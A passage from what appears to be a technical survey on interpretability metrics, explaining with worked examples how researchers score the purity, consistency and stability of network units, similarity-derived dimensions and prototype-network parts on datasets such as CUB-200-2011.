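Suppose 100 images show 20 cats, 20 dogs, 10 other mammals, 40 birds or fish, and 10 scenes without animals. A unit is active on 18 of the cats, 18 of the dogs, and no other images.

| Label | Images with the label | Purity | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Cat or dog | 40 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mammal | 50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
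| Animal | 90 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A unit that responds equally to cats and dogs looks evenly mixed if the vocabulary lists only species, but pure if it has the single entry "mammal". Purity can never fall when a label becomes broader, so purity alone would rate "animal" as highly as "cat or dog". IoU falls once the label becomes too broad. Here it shows that "mammal" fits better than "cat" but still includes animals that the unit doesn't respond to.

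The opposite problem arises if a unit is active on only the five Siamese cats among the 20 cats. Its purity is 1 when measured against "cat", but its IoU is 0.25. Both would be 1 if measured against a "Siamese cat" label.

Fong and Vedaldi found an example of the first problem. One AlexNet filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. The filter doesn't match a single species, but "torso of a farm animal" describes it well. Broden had no such entry, so the problem is as much a missing concept as a label that is too narrow.

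*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* gives some idea of how much the level of detail matters. For the strongest activations, human annotations and a segmentation model led to the same labels only 56% of the time. One unit was labeled "CD player" using the human annotations and "video player" using the model. The researchers tried to merge such labels under a broader term in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They attribute the disagreement to differences in the level of detail for 12% of the concepts, and to the limits of the vocabulary for another 36%.

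A broader label is justified only if the unit tracks the broader meaning. In Gemma's sparse autoencoders, Zhang and colleagues often found that the tokens on which one unit was active were mostly a subset of those on which another was active. For example, units for Reuters and CNN were active mostly on tokens that also activated a unit for news media. When the larger unit was active on less than 1% of tokens, the smaller unit's concept was a kind of the larger unit's concept in 70% of the pairs tested. When the larger unit was active on more than 10% of tokens, this was true of only 3% of pairs. A unit that is active on many tokens usually doesn't stand for a general concept.

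### Telling the causes apart for one unit

The beak unit has a purity of 0.8, a coverage of 0.4 and an IoU of 0.36. Its small active region limits its IoU to at most 0.5, so a researcher should first lower the threshold. If the unit then becomes active on the other beaks before it becomes active on anything else, the threshold caused the low score and the other explanations are unnecessary.

If the unit still misses the 12 beaks, the researcher can next learn a weighting of all the units on half of the patches and test it on the rest. A large improvement over the single unit, with other units active on the missed beaks, suggests that the concept is spread over several units. It also helps to look at which beaks the unit detects. If the eight it detects are all hooked and the ones it misses are all straight, "beak" is too broad a label for this unit. Both explanations can be true, because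 a network may represent "beak" with several units that each detect a different type.

Several explanations fit the two leg patches equally well, so telling them apart requires new images. If the unit responds to a combination of beaks and legs, it should be active on new beaks and new legs but not on antlers. If it responds to thin, hard body parts, it should be active on antlers too, and "beak" and "leg" are both too narrow. If the ten patches share an unlabelled property, such as the colour orange, the unit should be active on an orange fruit and inactive on a grey beak. If it is inactive on new legs, antlers and fruit, the two leg patches were probably noise.

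## How can distance show that a unit tracks one thing?

Overlap scores compare where a unit responds with regions that annotators have outlined and named. A unit that always responds to a bird's shoulder scores badly if the annotators marked only heads, backs and tails. But if the distance from where it responds to each of those parts hardly changes from bird to bird, the unit probably responds to the same place on each one.

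Nauta and colleagues count this kind of measurement as covariate homogeneity, along with studies that compare distances between words or objects in a learned space with people's judgements of meaning. Unlike distance within an image, which can test a single unit, these comparisons test a whole representation at once.

### Distance to a landmark

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph*, introduced a score called location instability. On each image, they find the point where a unit is most active and measure its distance to an annotated landmark, such as the centre of the head. They divide by the image's diagonal so that photographs of different sizes are comparable:

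d = ‖peak − landmark‖ / diagonal

They then take the standard deviation of *d* over the images, and average it over three landmarks:

Location instability = (√Var(d_head) + √Var(d_back) + √Var(d_tail)) / 3

Suppose there are three bird photographs and the only landmark is the head. One unit peaks on the beak in all three photographs, another peaks on the beak in two and on a leg in the third, and a third unit peaks on the shoulder in all three.

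| Unit | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Beak or leg | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Shoulder | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The shoulder unit and the mixed unit are equally far from the head on average, but only the mixed unit's distance varies. The score ignores the average distance, so a unit at a steady distance from a landmark scores as well as one directly on it. This is deliberate, since Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the shoulder as an example of a part that the score should recognise.

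*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) lists two advantages of the score. It allows a unit to represent a part that has no name, such as half of a head, and it doesn't depend on the size of the region the unit responds to, because it uses only a central point. A small active region therefore doesn't limit this score as it limits IoU.

Using only the peak also misses some errors. A unit that is always most active on the beak but also responds to the legs has low location instability, although its purity may be poor. The measure can also miss a unit that alternates between two places at the same distance from a landmark. Using several landmarks usually solves this, but the head, back and tail of a bird often lie nearly in a line, and a point above that line is nearly the same distance from each of them as its mirror image below.

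High instability doesn't prove that a unit is mixed, either. A unit that responds only to feathers may peak on the neck in one photograph and on the wing in the next, because feathers are all over the bird. It would look unstable even if its purity for "feathers" were perfect. The score is therefore suitable for parts but not for colours or textures.

### Ordinary and interpretable filters

Both papers use the score to test ways of making filters (channels) more consistent. Zhang, Cao and colleagues leave the network unchanged and split each filter's activations into several "part patterns", which become the nodes of their explanatory graph. To find these patterns, they look for activation peaks that keep a steady position relative to patterns in the layer above.

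Zhang, Wu and Zhu instead add a term to the training objective that pushes each filter in the top layers to be active in one place on images of one category, and inactive on images of other categories. Neither method learns from labelled parts, so the landmarks serve only to score the result.

Both papers report results for CUB-200-2011, the collection of bird photographs.

| Method | Network | Ordinary filters | New units |
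|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | ResNet-50 | 0.133 | 0.085 |
| Explanatory graph | ResNet-152 | 0.135 | 0.086 |
| Explanatory graph | VGG-16 | 0.140 | 0.064 |
| Explanatory graph | VAE-GAN (an image generator) | 0.194 | 0.107 |
| Interpretable filters | AlexNet | 0.150 | 0.070 |
| Interpretable filters | VGG-16 | 0.137 | 0.076 |
| Interpretable filters | VGG-M | 0.148 | 0.065 |
| Interpretable filters | VGG-S | 0.148 | 0.073 |

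The two methods are not directly comparable because the graph study used the 20 highest-scoring images for each pattern and the other study used the top 100.

For comparison, if a unit peaked at random points in a square photograph, the standard deviation would be about 0.10 for a landmark in the centre, 0.14 for one halfway between the centre and an edge, and 0.20 for one in a corner. The ordinary filters are therefore hardly steadier than random points, while the new units are clearly steadier.

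Another useful baseline would be a unit that always peaks in the middle of the image. Both studies cropped the photographs to the animal, which keeps landmarks in similar places, so such a unit might score well without detecting anything. Even a perfect head detector would not score zero, because its distance to the tail changes as the bird moves. The score has no natural pass mark, so it is best for comparing units on the same images.

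Zhang, Wu and Zhu also measured overlap, on photographs of six kinds of animal. They counted how often a filter's IoU with its best-matching part was above 0.2, a much stricter cut-off than the 0.04 of Network Dissection. For VGG-16, the average share of images above this cut-off rose from 0.495 to 0.770 with the new training.

The two scores disagreed in one of the 24 combinations of network and animal. For sheep in VGG-S, location instability improved from 0.141 to 0.088, but the overlap measure (IoU) fell from 0.287 to 0.251. The filters may have come to respond to places that are consistent from sheep to sheep but don't coincide with a labelled part. Only the distance score can detect that kind of consistency.

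The new training slightly lowered accuracy when the task was to recognise a single category. On the bird photographs, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. Accuracy rose when the networks had to tell the six animals apart, in one case from 81.9% to 88.0%.

### Distance between meanings

Words have no position in an image, but a model can represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that defines a point in a space. Words with similar meanings should then be close together.

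Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues (2014), in *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning*, tested this with 60 nouns. They built vectors from 16 billion words of web text, and in some versions added brain recordings of people viewing the nouns. Online workers also answered 218 questions about each noun, such as "Is it alive?" and "Can it bend?", on a scale from 1 to 5. The median answers formed a second vector for each noun.

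Fyshe and colleagues measured the distance between the nouns in each of the 1,770 possible pairs of 60 nouns, once with the learned vectors and once with the ratings, and correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation was 0.43 for dense vectors (almost no zeros) learned from text alone. It was higher for vectors that combined text and brain data, which also outperformed sparse vectors (mostly zeros) learned from text alone. The brain recordings apparently added information about meaning that the text statistics lacked.

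The sparse vectors also have dimensions that people can interpret. "Chair" scores highly on one dimension along with "seating" and "couches", and on another along with "supervisor" and "advisor". But the correlation doesn't test whether the dimensions are interpretable, and the dense vectors, which weren't designed to be interpretable, reached 0.43.

### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) started from human choices instead of text. They showed online workers unlabeled photographs of three objects and asked which object was least similar to the other two. From about 1.45 million choices among 1,854 objects, they learned a vector of non-negative numbers for each object.

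In their model, the similarity *s* of two objects is the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the numbers dimension by dimension and adding up the results. The probability that people pair objects *i* and *j*, and leave out *k*, is:

P(i, j) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "red". A cow has the values (2, 0), a fire engine (0, 2) and a ladybird (2, 1). The cow and the ladybird have a similarity of 4, the fire engine and the ladybird 2, and the cow and the fire engine 0. The model then predicts that 87% of people will choose the fire engine as the odd one out.

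The real model began with 90 dimensions, of which 49 remained after training. It predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets. Guessing would get a third right, and no model could exceed about 67.3% because people disagree.

Zheng and colleagues then compared the dimensions with 5,929 features that volunteers in an earlier study listed for 638 objects, such as "made of metal" and "is red". They first used all 49 dimensions together to predict each of the 100 most common features. The median AUC was 0.897, meaning that an object with the feature ranked above one without it about 90% of the time. Dense vectors derived from text did equally well but used 300 dimensions. This test shows that the vector contains information about the features, but each feature could still be spread over many dimensions.

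The reverse test is closer to covariate homogeneity. Zheng and colleagues predicted each dimension separately from the human features, with a median correlation of 0.58. "Is red" was by far the strongest predictor of one dimension, and others depended mainly on "made of metal" or "made of wood".

But even this doesn't measure purity, because the prediction can combine many features. The strongest predictors of one dimension included "is used in hospital", "has a lens" and "has a lid". That dimension may have a single theme, such as medical equipment, but a mixture of unrelated features could also produce a high correlation.

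### Why distances can't identify an axis

Rotating the two axes of the example by 45 degrees gives every object new values.

| Object | Animal | Red | Rotated axis 1 | Rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Ladybird | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |

The similarities are still 4, 2 and 0, and the distances between the objects are unchanged, so the model predicts the same choices. Yet the first rotated axis is high for all three objects and means something like "animal or red". Rotation preserves similarities in any number of dimensions. If *R* is a rotation matrix, then *RRᵀ* is the identity matrix, so (xR)(yR)ᵀ = xRRᵀyᵀ = xyᵀ.

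Fyshe and colleagues' correlations would be the same if every dimension were such a mixture. The AUC of 0.897 would also be the same, provided nobody rescaled the dimensions first, because Zheng and colleagues' type of classifier gives the same predictions after a rotation. Rotating AlexNet's units removed most of the unique detectors but left every distance between activations unchanged. Agreement in distance is evidence that a representation as a whole resembles human judgement, but not that any single dimension has one meaning, so it is questionable whether it belongs under covariate homogeneity.

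### What sparsity and non-negativity add

If all values must be zero or more, the rotated axes in the example are not allowed, because they give the cow and the ladybird negative values. The only permitted change is to swap the two axes. This depends on the cow having a value of zero for red and the fire engine having a value of zero for animal. If every object had some of both properties, small rotations would keep all the values positive, and we could not tell from the data which axes were right.

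Sparsity helps to choose among the remaining options. Zheng and colleagues penalise the sum of all the values during training. Ignoring minus signs, the sum is 7 on the original axes and 8.5 on the rotated ones, so the penalty favours the axes on which objects have more zeros.

Zheng and colleagues checked whether these constraints were enough by training the model 11 more times from different random starting points. On average, about 39 dimensions matched between two versions with a correlation of at least 0.8. Most of the 49 dimensions are therefore reproducible, but around a fifth depend on the starting point.

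Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, extend the approach to any table of similarities, including those computed from brain recordings or neural networks. In simulations with known dimensions, their method recovered the dimensions accurately when each object had only a few, and less accurately when the dimensions were diffuse and overlapping. They warn that a model with too many dimensions can use the extra ones to fit noise, and that these extra dimensions may still look meaningful.

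Sparsity can even reduce homogeneity. Zheng and colleagues show that their penalty tends to merge two very similar dimensions, because the penalty on the merged dimension is only about 71% of the total penalty on the two separate ones. Two concepts that usually occur together may therefore end up in one dimension. Neither constraint is defined in terms of human concepts, so researchers still have to test each dimension against them.

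### Odd-one-out choices by AI models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) later gave the same task to language models and to multimodal models, which also take images, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million choices and derived 66 interpretable dimensions from them. Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models agreed with human choices better than the language models did. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) applies the method to emotions.

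The method works even when a network doesn't answer questions. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) computed an image network's choices from its activations, by pairing the two images whose activations had the largest dot product. The study generated 20 million choices this way.

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 dimensions learned from 4.7 million human choices to train multimodal models. For each triplet, it removes one dimension at a time and recomputes the probability of the human choice. In the example above, removing "animal" lowers the probability of choosing the fire engine from 0.87 to 0.11, while removing "red" raises it to 0.96, so "animal" matters most. A language model then writes an explanation based on the most important dimension, and the multimodal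 model learns from both the explanation and the choice.

After this training, three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model, matched 56–57% of human choices on about 454,000 new triplets. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest achievable accuracy on this kind of task at about 67%, roughly 10 percentage points higher.

The dimensions in these studies are axes that researchers fitted to a set of choices, not units inside the models, and the choices depend only on similarities. A network could have a clear "animal" dimension in its choices even if each of its neurons responded to a mixture of animals, colours and tools. To find out whether a neuron represents "animal", researchers have to measure when that neuron is active.

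## How pure are clusters and prototypes?

Researchers can measure the purity of a single unit or a whole clustering. They can also measure a prototype's purity using the cluster of patches most similar to it. Published purity scores for prototypes on bird photographs range from 0.13 to 0.93, partly because researchers measured purity differently and used different image networks.

### Scoring a whole clustering

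Suppose an algorithm sorts 40 patches into three clusters. The first contains the same ten patches as the beak unit from the earlier examples, and the other two contain the remaining beaks and legs.

| | Beaks | Legs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Cluster 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The purity of a whole clustering is the share of patches that show the most common concept in their cluster:

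Purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ |Cₖ ∩ Lⱼ|

Here *Cₖ* is the set of patches in cluster *k*, *Lⱼ* is the set of patches that show concept *j*, and *N* is the number of patches. The example has a purity of (8 + 12 + 18)/40, or 0.95. This overall figure doesn't show that the weakest cluster has a purity of only 0.8, so anyone who wants to trust a particular label should check each cluster separately.

Inverse purity starts from the concepts instead. For each concept, it counts the patches in the cluster that contains most of them:

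Inverse purity = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₖ |Cₖ ∩ Lⱼ|

This gives (12 + 18)/40, or 0.75. It is lower than the purity because two clusters share the beaks.

Both scores use only the largest count and ignore how the rest is distributed. A cluster of eight beaks and two legs has the same purity as one with eight beaks, a leg and a twig, although the second is more mixed. Scores based on entropy use all the counts. The entropy of the concepts, *H(L)*, measures how uncertain we are about which concept a random patch shows:

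H(L) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

The share of patches that show concept *j* is *pⱼ*. With equal numbers of beaks and legs, the entropy is 1 bit. *H(L|C)* is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the patch's cluster, and the homogeneity score is the share of the uncertainty that the clusters remove:

Homogeneity = 1 − H(L|C) / H(L)

Clusters 2 and 3 leave no uncertainty. Cluster 1 leaves 0.72 bits but contains only a quarter of the patches, so *H(L|C)* is 0.18 and the homogeneity is 0.82. Unlike purity, homogeneity corrects for how common each concept is. If every cluster had the same mixture as the whole dataset, homogeneity would be zero, while purity would still be 0.5.

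The uncertainty that the clusters remove, *H(L) − H(L|C)*, is the mutual information *I(L; C)*. Normalised mutual information (NMI) usually divides it by the average of *H(L)* and *H(C)*, the entropy of the cluster memberships:

NMI = 2 · I(L; C) / [H(L) + H(C)]

*H(C)* is 1.54 bits in the example, so the NMI is 0.65, which is lower than the homogeneity because the clusters divide the patches more finely than the concepts do.

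Other ways of clustering the same 40 patches show how the scores can mislead.

| Clustering | Purity | Inverse purity | Homogeneity | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three clusters above | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| One cluster of beaks, one of legs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every patch in its own cluster | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.32 |
| All patches in one cluster | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Giving every patch its own cluster makes both purity and homogeneity perfect, but lowers inverse purity. It also lowers NMI, though not to zero, and NMI would be 0.43 if normalized by the geometric mean of the two entropies instead. Comparisons are therefore safest between clusterings with similar numbers of clusters.

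Nauta and Seifert trace the practice of using purity with inverse purity to Lakkaraju and Leskovec's work on time series, where a prototype was one representative data point of a cluster. Nauta and Seifert suggest using both measures for image patches too. But the best-known scores for prototypes measure only purity, so they don't penalise duplicates.

### Ten patches per prototype

The purity score of PIP-Net, the prototype network, uses 15 bird body parts, each marked as a single point on the CUB-200-2011 photographs. In *What Do You See in Common?*, Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues (2024) explain the calculation. For each prototype, they take the ten images with the highest activation and cut out a patch of 32 by 32 pixels around the peak in each. For every body part, they then calculate the share of the ten patches that contain its point. The highest share is the prototype's purity.

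Nauta and Seifert report average purity of up to 93% for PIP-Net. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lists results for several networks. The "backbone" in the table is the image network that turns a photograph into a grid of feature vectors.

| Prototype network | Backbone | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 0.13 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 0.35 |
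| ProtoPShare | ResNet-50 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.44 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.92 |

More than half of PIP-Net's lead over ProtoPNet disappears when both use a ResNet-50. The rest may come partly from how PIP-Net learns. During training, it receives two altered copies of each photograph, for example with different brightness. At every position in the grid, it divides a total weight of 1 among the prototypes, and the training penalises disagreement between the copies:

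Alignment loss = −(1/HW) Σ log(z′ · z″)

The grid has *H* × *W* positions, and *z′* and *z″* are the lists of weights at the same position in the two copies. The loss is zero only if both copies give all the weight to the same prototype at every position. The network could achieve this by assigning all patches to one prototype, so a second loss penalises prototypes that are inactive throughout a batch of images.

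This training discourages prototypes that depend on details such as exact brightness. The loss compares only copies of the same photograph, so it doesn't directly require the beaks of two different birds to share a prototype. PIP-Net doesn't use part labels in training, so its high purity doesn't come from learning the labels used to measure it.

The score tends to overstate purity because it is calculated from the best-scoring of 15 parts on only ten patches. A prototype that lands on a beak or a leg with equal probability would have an expected purity of about 0.62, not 0.5. One patch can also contain several marked points, such as the beak, forehead and crown, so even a purity of 1 may not show whether the prototype represents a beak or a whole head.

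### A finer grid

PIP-Net also locates its prototypes more precisely than most competing networks. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, note that it uses a grid of 28 by 28 positions, while many networks use 7 by 7. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each position is 8 pixels wide in the finer grid and 32 in the coarser one, which is the full width of the patch used to measure purity. With the coarser grid, a prototype that responds to a bird's beak may peak too far away for the patch to include the beak's marked point.

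Janusz and colleagues tested a version of PIP-Net with the coarse grid and found a purity of 0.34 on test images, compared with 0.93 for the original. But this version also kept most or all of the backbone fixed during training, so the grid may not explain the whole drop. A finer grid does not always raise purity. Manogaran and colleagues tried one in HPnet, an older network that arranges prototypes in a hierarchy, and its results did not improve.

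ProtoQuant is close to ordinary clustering. It leaves the backbone unchanged, learns a set of reference vectors called a codebook, and assigns each feature vector to the most similar entry. A classifier then uses these entries as prototypes. Their average purity was 0.47, close to ProtoPNet's 0.46 on the same test images. The standard deviation was about 0.25, so some clusters are much purer than others. Grouping the features of a good image network doesn't reliably produce one cluster per body part.

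### Consistency over a whole class

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed a stricter test in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. It uses every test image of the prototype's class instead of the ten best matches. In ProtoPNet, for example, each prototype's class is one bird species.

In each image, they draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the prototype's peak and record which body parts are inside it. They then calculate how often each part appears over all the images of the class. If the most frequent part appears in at least 80% of them, the prototype counts as consistent. The network's consistency score is the share of its prototypes that pass:

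Consistency = (1/M) Σₚ [max(aₚ) ≥ 0.8]

*M* is the number of prototypes, *aₚ* is the list of part frequencies for prototype *p*, and the bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. A prototype whose box contains the beak in eight of ten images just passes, while seven would be too few. Huang and colleagues show two prototypes for the yellow-billed cuckoo, one that landed on the head in 97% of the images and another that moved between the wing, belly and feet.

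Their companion measure, the stability score, tests whether the prototype stays in place when the image changes slightly. They add random noise to each image, draw the box again and check whether it contains exactly the same parts:

Stability = the average of [o(x) = o(x + noise)] over images and prototypes

Here *o(x)* is the list of parts in the box for image *x*. A stable prototype need not represent one concept. If its box always falls on the beak in one photograph and the leg in another, regardless of noise, the prototype is perfectly stable but mixed. A prototype whose box always falls on the background also scores perfectly, because its list of parts is empty both times. Conversely, a small shift that brings the forehead into the box counts as a failure even if the beak is still in it.

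Huang and colleagues applied both scores to networks with five different backbones. The table gives the lowest and highest result for each, in percent.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
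| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

Fewer than a third of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed the consistency test, although its boxes still contained the same parts under noise more than half the time. Many of its prototypes therefore seem to be mixed but fairly stable.

### Why prototypes drift, and what accuracy has to do with it

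Huang and colleagues identify two reasons why a prototype may match different parts in different images. First, the deeper layers of a network can lose spatial information, so a peak in the grid may not correspond to the same place in the photograph. Second, ProtoPNet is trained to tell similar species apart. A prototype for the wing of a chipping sparrow must not respond to the almost identical wing of a field sparrow, which makes "wing" a poor pattern to learn.

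Their network addresses both problems. It lets each prototype count only towards its own class, and it trains the deep layers to preserve the early layers' pattern of similarities between places in the image. With a ResNet-34 backbone, ordinary ProtoPNet scored 15.1% on consistency. The largest gain came from more routine changes, including a different similarity function and a penalty that keeps a class's prototypes distinct, which raised the score to 52.9%. Limiting each prototype to its own class then raised it to 67.5%, and preserving the early layers' similarities raised it to 70.6%.

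The more accurate networks in the table generally have higher consistency. Within ProtoPNet, classes with more consistent prototypes also had higher accuracy, and consistency rose during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that a network makes mistakes if its prototypes compare the head of one bird with the stomach of another.

Yet better features can evidently improve accuracy while the prototypes remain mixed. In the same study, ProtoTree's accuracy reached 82.2% with a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs, but its consistency was 16.4%, about the same as with the backbones that gave it an accuracy of around 70%. ProtoQuant was also more accurate than PIP-Net on the bird photographs with the same type of backbone (87.6% against 84.3%), despite its much lower purity.

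### The threshold, the window and the missing parts

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, use the consistency score but criticise its design. They call the 0.8 threshold arbitrary. If every prototype in one network found its best part in 79% of images, and every prototype in another did so in 81%, the consistency scores would be 0% and 100%. They prefer a "soft" score that averages the frequencies without a threshold:

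Soft consistency = (1/M) Σₚ max(aₚ)

The two networks would then score 0.79 and 0.81. Most of the soft scores that Carmichael and colleagues calculated were between 0.6 and 0.8, just below the threshold, where a small improvement can greatly change a network's official score. The soft score is better for comparing networks, but an average of 0.7 may mean that all prototypes are moderately consistent, or that most are perfect and the rest useless. Publishing the full distribution of scores would show which is true.

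The window's size is also arbitrary. Carmichael and colleagues object that it is the same for every network, however large the region a prototype depends on. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the 72-pixel box covers about 10% of the image, while PIP-Net's 32-pixel patch covers about 2%. The larger box is more likely to include the right part by accident, so the consistency test is more lenient about location than PIP-Net's test. It is also stricter about which images count, so a purity of 0.6 is not equivalent to a consistency of 60%.

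Their third objection is that the dataset marks only bird parts. Prototypes often respond to the sea, branches or a human hand, which can help tell species apart. A prototype that always responds to water is consistent in the ordinary sense but will probably fail the test.

CUB lists a bird's left and right eyes, legs and wings separately. Carmichael and colleagues merge each pair, because a good eye prototype should work whichever way the bird faces. They also ignore parts that aren't visible in a photograph. Both choices make the test easier to pass. Carmichael and colleagues compare their results with Huang and colleagues' published figures for other networks, so some of their network's advantage may come from the scoring.

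The method for placing the box can matter more than any of these choices. The usual method enlarges the grid of activations to the size of the photograph and finds its peak. Carmichael and colleagues instead calculate which pixels can influence each grid position, because without this calculation it is doubtful that the displayed patch is what activated the prototype. They applied both methods to the same trained networks, using boxes of the same size.

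| Backbone | Consistency, usual method | Consistency, new method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cut off at an early layer | 25.2% | 59.2% |
| VGG-16 | 44.1% | 69.5% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 53.5% | 47.9% |

For ResNet-18, the consistency score more than doubled without any change to the prototypes. A low score can therefore mean that the box is in the wrong place.

Schlinge and colleagues also changed the formula. They compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, all with a ResNet-50 and a 7 by 7 grid, and found low consistency in all three. PIP-Net's consistency was slightly higher than the others' but well below its published purity. They conclude that prototypes usually represent several parts across the whole test set, even if each looks coherent in a single image.

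That conclusion is plausible, but their score is weak evidence for it because it averages the frequencies of all the parts instead of taking the most frequent one. If the average includes all 15 parts in CUB, a prototype whose box always contains the beak and nothing else scores 1/15, or about 0.07. A less specific prototype whose box always contains five parts of the head scores 5/15, or about 0.33. A precise prototype can therefore get a low score. Their networks were also 5–10% less accurate than the original versions, so they may not show what these designs can achieve.

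### One part in several species

Manogaran and colleagues needed a stricter form of purity because they use prototypes to look for traits that related species share. Their network, HComP-Net, is organized by the evolutionary tree of 190 bird species and learns prototypes for each branch. A branch's prototype should detect the same trait in every species on that branch. A prototype that detects only a lion's mane, for instance, would not describe a trait that lions share with bobcats, which have no mane.

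A prototype's purity is calculated from its ten strongest images in each species. Each part is scored by its frequency in the species where it appears least often, and the prototype's purity is the highest of these scores.

| | Species A | Species B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Beak | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This prototype has a purity of 0.5. Pooling the 20 patches would give 0.6 for either part and hide how rarely the prototype finds the beak in species B.

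HComP-Net also learns which prototypes to mask, or leave out of its explanations. It multiplies together a prototype's highest activation in each species, so a prototype that reaches 0.9 in lions and 0.1 in bobcats gets 0.09. It tends to mask prototypes with low products, although the classifier can still use them. The full method masked about 17% of the prototypes. Average purity was 0.77 for the prototypes it kept, 0.29 for those it masked, and 0.14 for HPnet's.

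The gap between 0.77 and 0.29 shows that the mask works, but not that the masked prototypes are incoherent. If a species lacks the trait, the prototype's strongest patches in that species may show almost anything, and the weakest species determines the score. The mane detector would therefore score badly even if all its strongest patches in lions showed manes. HPnet is also a weak baseline. It classified only 36% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 70% for HComP-Net and 83% for PIP-Net, which has no hierarchy.

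Some of the gain comes from the training method borrowed from PIP-Net. Without the mask and without the loss that encourages prototypes to appear in every species, HComP-Net already had a purity of 0.68. The loss alone raised this to 0.72, and the mask alone to 0.75.

### Splitting a mixed prototype

A prototype that represents both heads and wings can be fixed by splitting it in two. Michalski and colleagues' method, YoursProtoP, does this in a trained PIP-Net. It copies the prototype and sorts its patches into two sets, either automatically or with a user's help. It then trains the original on one set and the copy on the other, using a third set of unrelated patches to train both to stay inactive elsewhere. The other prototypes and the backbone don't change during this step.

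One method automatically finds prototypes that may mix concepts. It links patches with similar feature vectors and looks for groups in which every patch is linked to every other. A prototype with two such groups is probably mixed, and the method starts with the prototypes whose groups differ most.

They first tested the method on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds built from 26 parts, where the exact outline of every part is known. For this dataset they defined "pattern purity" as 1/k, where *k* is the number of different combinations of parts in a prototype's ten strongest patches. Pattern purity can differ considerably from ordinary purity.

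| Ten strongest patches | Purity | Pattern purity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten show only a beak | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nine show a beak, one a leg | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Five show a beak, five a leg | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten show a beak, and five of these also a wing | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Pattern purity detects the unwanted wing in the last row, which ordinary purity misses. But it penalizes a single stray leg as much as an even mixture, so it is better at detecting impurity than at measuring how much there is. On FunnyBirds, pattern purity rose most with the first few splits, and accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

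On the real bird photographs, Michalski and colleagues split the ten prototypes that their method ranked as most mixed. The average purity of these prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Some improvement is expected, because splitting a cluster can never lower the purity of the clustering. Their table lists the 0.90 next to the average purities of whole networks, although the 0.90 describes only the prototypes selected for splitting.

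Eighteen people also examined the ten prototypes and on average judged 91.7% of them inconsistent, even though the purity before splitting was 0.84. This is probably because the marked points record only the part of the bird. A prototype that combines heads of different colours can have perfect purity but may look like two concepts to a person. After the split, the participants rated 88.3% of the prototypes as more consistent, but they had sorted the patches themselves, so they may have been inclined to approve of the result.

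Participants agreed with one another on 89% of the assignments for birds but on only 50% for photographs of cats and dogs. Michalski and colleagues suspect that many of the cat and dog prototypes contained more than two concepts, which made it hard to sort their patches into two groups.

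## How much does one latent dimension tell about one concept?

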